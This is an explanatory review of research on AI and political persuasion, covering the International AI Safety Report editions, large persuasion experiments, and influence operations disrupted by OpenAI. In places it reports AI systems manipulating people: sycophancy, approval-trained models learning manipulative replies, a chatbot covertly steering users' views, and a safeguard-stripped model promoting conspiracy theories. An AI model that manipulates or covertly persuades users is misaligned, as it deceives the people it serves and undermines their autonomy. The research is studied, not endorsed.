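# Evidence gaps on AI and public opinion in the International AI Safety Report 2025

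## What the 2025 report said about AI and public opinion

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and its risks. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, thirty countries agreed to support such a review. The UK, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK Government's official page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That edition came out on 29 January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and it makes no policy recommendations.

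Section 2.1.2 of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), "Manipulation of public opinion", covers the use of AI-generated text, images and video to shift what a population believes, for instance to affect an election. The report presents good evidence that general-purpose AI largely removes the trade-off propagandists used to face between quality and quantity, because it very cheaply produces material that people often cannot tell from human work. According to the report, there is no scientific consensus on how this material affects a society.

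### From an intention to an effect

A diagram in the section shows the steps needed to manipulate public opinion. Someone has to form the intention, make the content and get it in front of people. Those people then have to change their beliefs, and enough of them have to do so to affect society. A campaign can fail at any step, so showing that AI performs one step well does not prove that it affects society.

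The evidence is strong for the making of content but weaker for the stages that follow. In the diagram's caption, the International AI Safety Report 2025 attributes this to "research gaps rather than a proven ineffectiveness of such campaigns". This warning applies both to readers who fear AI propaganda and to readers who dismiss it, since either could misuse the limited evidence. The caption also allows for an effect that the diagram doesn't show. People might come to distrust information in general, which could harm society even if nobody's opinion on any particular subject had measurably changed.

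The writers never list what is unknown, but six open questions come up in the course of their text:

- Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life. They cite several experiments in which AI-written messages shifted opinions, and add that the real-world reach of these effects "remains understudied".
- What false content does to a population, whoever makes it. In the review of research they cite, only eight of 99 studies tried to measure impact.
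- How common manipulation campaigns are. They call data on prevalence limited. They do cite a study of an AI-powered network of fake social media accounts, but one network gives no rate.
- Whether the bottleneck is making content or spreading it. If it is spreading, better generators should change little.
- Whether trust in information will erode or society will adapt, as it did to image-editing software.
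- How far anyone can rely on detection tools and watermarks, which moderately skilled people can usually get around.

The section also contains no measurement of AI's effect on the 2024 elections, although the writing period ran until 5 December, a month after the US presidential vote. The one figure on that subject comes from a Pew Research Center survey, in which a majority of Americans were highly concerned that people would use AI to create fake information about the candidates. This finding does not show whether such fakes changed any votes.

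### The eight studies of impact

The section's case that research on impact is scarce rests mostly on the figure of eight in 99. *Misinformation about fake news* (Miró-Llinares and Aguerri, 2021) collected the most-cited articles that mentioned the term "fake news". Of the 99 articles, 42 were theoretical, 15 were about something else, and 42 reported results of their own, so the eight are about a fifth of the empirical work.

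The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes eight studies as attempts to measure "direct impacts", but they mostly used browsing histories and social media data to count who came across false stories. Seven concern the 2016 US presidential election and one concerns Brexit, the UK's vote that year to leave the European Union. In one study, fake news made up 5.9% of the news each user consumed in the month before the election. In another, limited to Twitter, it made up 1.18% of the political news users saw, and 1% of the sample accounted for 80% of fake news consumption.

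Such small and concentrated exposure makes it less likely that fake news decided the election. But exposure figures do not measure how fake news affected the people who saw it, and Miró-Llinares and Aguerri conclude that none of the studies can establish a causal link to the result. They also object to how researchers define fake news. Most researchers use fact-checkers' lists of stories or websites, which omit much of the false material that governments and established media spread. A wider definition might well have produced higher exposure figures.

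All 99 articles date from 2020 or earlier, before chatbots were in wide use. They show that researchers had barely begun to measure impact, and they cannot show whether AI has made any difference. The International AI Safety Report 2025 also notes that low consumption of fake news does not prove that people are resilient to manipulation.

### Would people share it?

The section's main new evidence comes from an experiment in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2024). The researchers showed 988 people in the United States twenty short false statements about COVID-19. People had written ten of them, which came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the other ten when the researchers asked it for an incorrect statement about the disease. Participants did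 not know that every statement was false or that a machine had written half of them. They rated each statement's accuracy from 0 to 4 and answered whether they would share it on their social media.

They gave the AI-written items an average accuracy score 19.67% lower than the human-written ones. Yet they were about equally willing to share the two kinds: 11.94% of answers for the AI items were "yes", against 11.59% for the human items, a gap that chance could easily produce. (The researchers left out "don't know" answers, roughly a tenth of the total.)

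Bengio and the other writers infer from this that fabricated content "can easily go viral" whether a person or a machine made it. The experiment cannot support that inference. Participants only said whether they would share each item, and Bashardoust and colleagues point out that asking people to post fake news on their own accounts would have been highly unethical. Even if every stated intention were sincere, a sharing rate does not determine how far a post spreads. At 12%, a post keeps spreading only if each share brings it to more than about eight new readers, since 8.3 × 0.12 is roughly 1. The number of new readers depends on the poster's followers and how the platform ranks posts. Neither affected the survey, which showed every item to every participant.

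The study is also weak evidence that the statements changed people's beliefs. Participants rated each statement only once, so there is no earlier rating to compare, and there was no control group that didn't see the statements. Willingness to share a statement is a poor measure of belief in it. The correlation between accuracy ratings and sharing answers was only 0.162, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people evidently share statements for other reasons too.

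The section also repeats a more alarming number from the same experiment, that nearly 99% of participants failed at least once to identify AI-generated fake news. This is the share of participants who rated at least one of the ten AI-written falsehoods as accurate, not the share who failed to recognise that AI had written them. The figure is high mostly because each participant had ten chances to make a mistake. On average, participants misjudged 36.3% of the AI items, and a person with an independent 36.3% chance of error on each of ten items would err at least once with probability 1 − 0.637¹⁰, or 98.9%. The same calculation for the human-written items, where the error rate was 49.6%, gives 99.9%.

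The 20% accuracy gap also may not hold for AI writing in general. An earlier experiment by Spitale and colleagues, which used Twitter-style posts, found that people were more likely to believe false posts by the older model GPT-3 than false posts by humans. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the type of content explains the difference. Their choice of items may also have mattered, because the human falsehoods had already drawn enough attention for someone to fact-check them, while GPT-4 wrote its falsehoods in response to a single plain request.

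### What this leaves policymakers with

Bengio and the other writers name several difficulties for governments, and the uncertainty about impact makes the rest harder. Platforms can reduce the reach of suspect content through moderation, labels and source ratings, which the writers consider often relatively effective. But these methods all involve someone deciding which speech other people get to see, and it is hard to say whether that is justified when the size of the harm is unknown. The writers also mention legal liability but do not develop the point. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to hold the maker of a fabricated video, the company behind the model or the platform that carried it responsible.

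Detection is not a lasting solution, because AI systems improve and users change their behaviour, so a tool that works on this year's output may miss next year's. Detectors can also do harm by flagging human work as AI-generated. The International AI Safety Report 2025 cites a study that tested seven AI-text detectors and found that they often made this mistake with the work of non-native English writers.

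### The change of emphasis in 2026

In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) renamed the section "Influence and manipulation", dropping public opinion from the title. Much of the section's focus moved from content broadcast by campaigns to interactions between one person and a chatbot. They attributed this shift to growing use. OpenAI's ChatGPT had grown from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in a year, and tens of millions of people were using AI companions. Research had turned towards sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, and towards emotional exploitation.

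This changes the first step of the path in the 2025 diagram, which begins with somebody who intends to manipulate. Bengio and colleagues also include cases where nobody intends to manipulate, such as when a company trains a model on users' approval, the training happens to reward manipulative replies, and the model's influence grows as people come to depend on it.

Bengio and colleagues also make a distinction that the 2025 section does not. Persuasion in the broad sense is any change in what someone believes, wants or does that another party causes by communicating with them, fairly or not. Manipulation is influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast manipulation with "rational persuasion", which relies on honest argument and leaves people with beliefs they truly endorse, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the line between them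 falls. Most experiments cannot show which of the two occurred, because they measure how far opinions moved but seldom whether people understood what was influencing them. Bengio and colleagues describe one of the best-known results in the field, that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, as arguably a benefit.

Unlike its predecessor, the new section has a passage on evidence gaps. Researchers understand little about how AI manipulation works or whether AI is as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones. Some studies have found lasting effects, but these still need testing under realistic conditions, which is ethically difficult. Researchers also need to study the role of AI systems that distribute content, such as those on social media platforms, and how people's relationships with AI will change as they use it more closely.

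Only the questions about realistic conditions and distribution overlap much with the 2025 gaps. Elections and general trust do not appear in the passage, though nobody had closed those gaps. Elsewhere in the section, Bengio and colleagues still find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it is more effective there than human manipulation.

### How researchers express the size of an effect

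Bengio and colleagues list seven experiments in a table and caution that they used different measures. The table gives the treatment effects in percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. A treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between people randomly given a message or conversation and people who were not.

Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 1,000 people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a new tax, and the other half to talk to it about gardening. Afterwards, 56% of the first group and 50% of the second support the tax. The treatment effect is 6 percentage points, or a 12% relative increase, and a headline writer could use either number.

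Many experiments instead measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. If the treatment group averages 54 and the control group 50, the treatment effect is 4 points. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this does not mean that 4 people in 100 changed sides. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2 standard deviations.

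The gardening group matters as much as the arithmetic because it serves as a comparison group. Many persuasion studies ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation with a chatbot, but opinions can change in between for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. Without a comparison group, a researcher cannot separate those changes from persuasion.

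## How much AI messages and conversations change minds in experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same plan. Researchers recruit paid participants through an online platform and ask how much they agree with a political statement. They then randomly assign each person either to a message or chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which typically chats with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone answers the same question again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average answers.

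*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is probably the largest study of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They had to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but on average they completed seven, which took about nine minutes.

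The researchers report 76,977 participants, which the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) rounds to nearly 77,000. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives the number as more than 42,000 without explaining the difference. The smaller figure may be the number of different people who took part, with anyone who joined more than one of the three experiments counted once.

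On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the side the model argued for, and moved those who had initially disagreed 15.2 points. Someone who began at 40 and moved by the overall average would end just below the midpoint, still slightly opposed. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the average shift rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among those who had initially disagreed.

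### Conversations and fixed messages

Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (a relative gain of 41%) for OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) for the larger GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41 and 3.60 ÷ 0.52), roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A chatbot can answer a person's objections and, in nine minutes, supply far more material than fits in 200 words, but the experiment does not separate these two advantages.

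A month later the researchers asked some participants again. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Larger models or better training?

The usual measure of a model's scale is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training it. Hackenburg and colleagues took open models of very different sizes and tuned them all for conversation in the same way, so that scale was the main thing that varied. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 1.83 more points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.25). Rounded, this gives

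extra shift = 1.8 × log₁₀(compute ratio)

If each tenfold increase in training compute moves people 1.8 points further, a model with 100 times the compute of another would move them 3.6 points further. Doubling the compute would add only about half a point (1.8 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.5).

An earlier experiment, in which 24 models each wrote single messages, found less benefit from size. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, and that extra size added little once a model could write coherently and keep to the subject. The two results are partly compatible, because the later formula also describes diminishing returns, with each further 1.8 points requiring ten times as much compute as the last. A long conversation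 may also give a capable model more chances to use its abilities than a short message does.

The formula does not hold for commercial models, which companies post-train using undisclosed methods that differ between companies. Among these models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between compute and persuasion. The estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Outside estimates suggest that xAI's Grok-3 took about twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o, so the formula predicts that Grok-3 would be about 2 points more persuasive. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 2.7 points more persuasive than Grok-3. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two differ only in post-training. Under the formula, a gain of that size would require about a hundredfold increase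 in compute.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their more successful method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the reward model chose one. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 points for commercial ones. The method raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no reliable difference.

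Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, not shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. In their first experiment, conversations raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted under a minute and a typical conversation ran to seven turns, so exposure was not equal. Across the two experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was the least.

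Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability, but capability can't explain how the models ranked. Grok 4 came last, even though it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a difficult expert-level exam. Post-training more likely explains the differences between leading models, but companies disclose too little about model size or training for outsiders to prove it.

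### Facts, true and false

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions. The most effective, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

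This reduced accuracy. A model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims seems to make more false ones too, and participants are persuaded by the number of claims.

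Asking for facts may not make every model more persuasive. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, the same instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly increased the effects of the other three models.

### Does it help to know the listener?

An older fear about AI propaganda is that a model could tailor its arguments to each person's character and circumstances. Experimental results differ on how much more persuasive this makes the arguments.

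Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance. In debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with personal details was the more persuasive side about 64% of the time, a smaller advantage than the 81% increase in odds may suggest.

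*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored and untailored messages by GPT-4 and found no reliable difference. The *Science* study found a difference of only 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any of its three tailoring methods. One method gave the model the participant's opening opinion and reasons. The other two used personal and political details to train the model or choose its replies. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* puts the positive results at around 3 percentage points.

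Differences in study design explain part of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares an AI given personal data with a human given none, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the data. The *Science* study and the microtargeting study compare the same kind of AI with and without personal data, which is a fairer test of what the data add. Even without such data, a chatbot can adapt to the views people express in conversation. The kind of data may also matter. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile worked better, and suggest that differing definitions of personalisation account for some of the conflicting results. For ordinary demographic and political data, the best estimate is a small gain.

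### A contest with expert persuaders

A shift of 9 or 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best specialists. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for.

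| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

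Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly had a much clearer effect. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

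The tie suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, and that its individual arguments are no better than an expert's. It does not show which part of the restriction mattered, because speed, length and the number of claims were all reduced at once. The rules also limited the humans somewhat, since unlike a campaign worker at a keyboard, they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply.

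In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. When the donation group received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

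### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may not be a good guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether conversations with an AI lead people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

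The chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18. These figures are imprecise because there are so few data points, so a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 could easily produce the first one. They also compare chatbot versions, not individuals, so they don't rule out a link between a person's opinion and whether that person signs.

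Other results from the same experiments strengthen the evidence for a gap between opinion and action. Of the eight instructions, the one to provide facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues liken this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of what a campaign would want from a chatbot.

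### Can AI promote a falsehood as well as refute one?

The 2026 safety report listed this among its open questions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to a model that argued for or against it. The researchers' fact-check found that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

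Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed promoted it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar results, so its safeguards made little difference. The study had no control group without a relevant conversation, because earlier studies of this type had found almost no change in such groups. The before-and-after figures therefore assume that belief would have barely changed without the conversation, but the comparison between promoting the theory and arguing against it is still sound because participants were randomly assigned.

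Arguing against a theory was, however, more likely to change someone's mind dramatically. Of the participants who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the effect of its arguments for theories fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of its arguments against them barely changed. Sometimes it ignored its instructions to promote a theory and argued against it. The remaining effect shows that a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

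The last of the four experiments used newer models and added a test of sharing. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it had little effect. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe. However, as in the earlier study of AI-written fake news, nobody actually posted anything.

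In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. But everyone the AI had misled received that correction immediately, which would seldom happen outside a study.

### What paid, attentive participants cannot show

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to pay attention. An experiment that assigns everyone a conversation cannot estimate how many people would choose to have one. In the contest with experts, the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Simon argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is harder. If only one adult in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 9.4 points, average opinion across the population would shift by less than 0.1 points, even before the effect began to fade.

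A related difficulty is that the control groups chatted about neutral subjects, whereas a voter who talks to a political chatbot might otherwise have watched an advertisement or argued with a friend. If the chatbot replaces another source of persuasion, its net effect could be smaller than the measured one, or even in the opposite direction.

Results from one topic or country may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and found that the effects of a manipulative model differed between countries and between public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so developers cannot estimate the effect on people just by counting them in transcripts.

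The studies also measured small actions, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus, which demand far less of people than changing their vote or refusing a vaccine. Most participants had no history with the chatbot and talked to it once, or a few times on different issues. People who use the same assistant every day might come to trust it more, or learn to discount its claims about politics, and researchers cannot tell which from a single conversation.

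## Whether AI persuasion reaches the public and moves elections

A rough estimate of how many people a persuasion campaign changes needs four numbers:

people changed = people targeted × share who engage × average shift × share of the shift that lasts

Experiments with paid participants measure the third number and sometimes the fourth. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters and 1,700 (1.7%) reply. In a 2026 field experiment described below, one openly persuasive conversation changed the answers of a net 21 people in every 100 to a yes-or-no question about a policy. If the chatbot's conversations worked as well, a net 357 people (1,700 × 0.21) would change their answers. If about 40% of the effect lasted a month, as it did for GPT-4o in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, that would leave roughly 143 people, or one in 700 of those texted.

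This calculation combines studies of different people in different settings, so it is only an illustration. The reply rate alone could change the result a lot. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the organisations Defend Our Courts and Convos used a chatbot to text undecided voters in support of the candidate Chris Taylor. Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied. That reply rate, about 0.9%, would reduce the 357 to about 190. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave a much higher range of 5–10% in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). At 10%, the result would be 2,100.

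According to Santalucia, 10–20% of people who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts. If only those people moved by 21 points, the 1,700 replies would yield between 36 and 71 changed answers. People also choose whether to reply to a political text, and some of those who do probably agree with the campaign already.

A few hundred voters can still decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two. But few elections are that close, and getting someone to answer a policy question differently falls well short of changing their vote.

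### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

People who ignore a campaign's texts may still talk to an AI assistant every day. If the assistant quietly favoured one side, it would not need to win their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility in a field experiment, a randomised test carried out in ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

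- The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second used the same chatbot without the hidden persuasion.
- The third also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion through hints shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The open conversation's effect was therefore about 11 times as large on the first measure and 21 times as large on the second.

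Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their study is the most direct evidence so far that the usual laboratory design leaves out an important factor, users' ability to avoid such conversations. Consistent with this, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when explicitly told to argue a side but had no detectable effect when they simply gave information.

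The finding may not apply more widely. The experiment covered only one economic policy, and people may hold firmer or looser views on other subjects and ask a chatbot about them more often. The chatbot also discussed the policy only when the topic came up, so a small effect could mean that people resisted the arguments or that they rarely saw them. The distinction matters little for an assistant that behaves this way, but an operator willing to be less subtle could have the chatbot raise the subject more often.

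The estimate is also close to the limit of what a study this size can detect. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of √(2/1,050), or about 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the covert effect of 0.034. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would make the comparison more precise, but the true effect could plausibly be zero or a few times larger than the estimate.

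One point could matter a lot to somebody who controls a popular assistant. Among 100,000 users it would mean 1,000 changed answers, nearly three times the 357 in the texting example, because every user counts as reached. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects would partly cancel across a divided population. An assistant that favoured one side would have to persuade people on the other side. If half the electorate opposed a measure and 1% of that half switched, the margin would change by one point. That would change the result of a very close referendum, but not of most others.

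### The dispute over distribution

The 2025 safety report left open whether making content or spreading it is the harder part of a campaign. Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that spreading it is harder. In their view, anyone who wants misinformation can already find plenty, most people get their news from established outlets, and a small, motivated minority consumes most of the misinformation. More false stories, or better written ones, would mostly compete for that same small audience. Tadepalli (2026) applies a similar argument to chatbots in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that their ability to win a debate doesn't let them make people listen to one.

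Surveys give some evidence that AI persuasion may have limited reach. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered US voters, in which 15% expected to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates and 68% expected to use news articles. Campaigns could use AI to contact the other voters uninvited, but this can put them off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them, and varied whether a person or a chatbot made the contact and whether it was trying to change their mind. Respondents viewed contact more negatively when it came from an AI, and also when it aimed to persuade.

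*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it and simulates what a campaign would pay for both. It estimates that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of attracting people to it, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can buy more advertising far more easily than it can find more people willing to chat, which limits how many voters it could persuade at the lower cost.

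Researchers on the other side reply that AI makes distribution cheaper as well. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder and colleagues describe groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, join real communities and coordinate with one another. An operator could use these accounts both to spread a fringe opinion and to make it look common, and people take cues from what they think others believe. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is a warning about what AI agents could do and does not measure an actual campaign.

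### A propaganda site and seven invented journalists

Two real cases allow a partial test. The first is a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models in 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared the site's output before and after the change. After it, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

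This is good evidence that AI helps a working propagandist produce material, which laboratory studies could only suggest. But the study compares one site over time, and other things may have changed along with the software. Above all, it counts articles and doesn't measure whether greater output brought a larger audience. The survey can't show this either, because it gave the articles to people who would probably never have visited the site.

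The second case shows more about distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published on 8 October, describes an Iranian group that used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. Almost 100 articles appeared under those names in roughly a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The fake bylines do not mean that every story was fake.

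The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material travels beyond the accounts that planted it. Since one group produced both with the same tool, the difference is probably due largely to the channel, because the articles reached an existing readership and the comments had none.

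An earlier Iranian operation had the same problem. In January 2025 one of its accounts on X had 157 followers and followed 895 others, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category 2. OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It finds that operations that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

So far this favours the view that attention is scarce. But the Iranian group needed editors to accept its work, and fluent English helped persuade them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR, in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), that an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years ago. If better writing helps get work into real outlets, then AI has also made distribution easier, though only where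 somebody reads submissions. Some of the success required less skill, since at least one of the personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

The Russian operators of the widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has found used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to generate fake material. In one report, they described impersonating a regional education authority in Peru to get schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, but its reach came mainly from an impersonation email and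 existing Polish resentment of Bandera, neither of which required a language model.

These ratings describe how far material spread. One of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many people read the articles or changed their minds because of them. OpenAI also warns that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A company can report only the campaigns it catches on its own service, so the 30 would not include an operation that carefully ran an open model on its own computers. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, gives examples from Anthropic's monitoring of its model Claude, which Iranian state propagandists used to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. She accepts that AI increases the quantity and improves the quality of such work, but leaves open whether it shifts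 public opinion.

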